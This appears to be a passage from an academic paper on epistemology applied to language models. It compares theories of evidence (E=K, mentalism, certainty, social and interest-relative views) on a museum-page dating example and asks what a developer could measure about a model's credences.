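| Theory | Evidence in the good case | Evidence in the bad case | What a developer would have to measure |
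|---|---|---|---|
| E=K | The date, if the model knows it | At most, that the page gives 1935 | What the model took in, and whether the page is right and reliable |
| Present mental states | The model's state on reading the page | The same state | Internal activity, and whether it is the right kind of state |
| Certainty | Whatever the model is certain of | The same, even if false | Credences, and a threshold for certainty |
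| Facts within reach | The date and that the page gives it, even if overlooked | That the page gives 1935, even if overlooked | The window, the page's source, and what similar models can take in |
| Grounds for knowledge, including a community's | The date, for the model and the community | 1938 for the community; at most, what the page gives for the model | Every step from the museum's records to the answer |
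| Interests | The date, if little is at stake | At most, that the page gives 1935 | The stakes, and how probable the date is on the other evidence |

The choice of theory hardly matters when a prompt truthfully describes everything relevant and the model takes in all of it, as in the experiments with coin tosses and invented proteins. The description in such cases determines the right credence on any of these theories, unless the stakes are very high.

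The theories disagree about a model that reads the museum page and ends with a credence of 0.95. Under E=K, that credence is slightly too low if the model learned the date from the page, and much too high if the page was wrong. On Feldman and Conee's theory, it is too high in both cases. A subjective Bayesian would say 0.95 could be right if the model already trusted such pages enough.

If the model overlooks the sentence and stays at 0.2, only Simion would say that it has neglected evidence it had. Every theory except the certainty theory implies that a model has gone wrong if it is sure of the false date and refuses to accept the museum's correction.

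The theories also differ in how much a developer could find out in practice. Kim and colleagues could compare models' confidence with the quality of each passage because they had chosen the passages. A developer whose model searches the open web can measure its confidence just as easily, but would have to check every page the model had read to make the same comparison.
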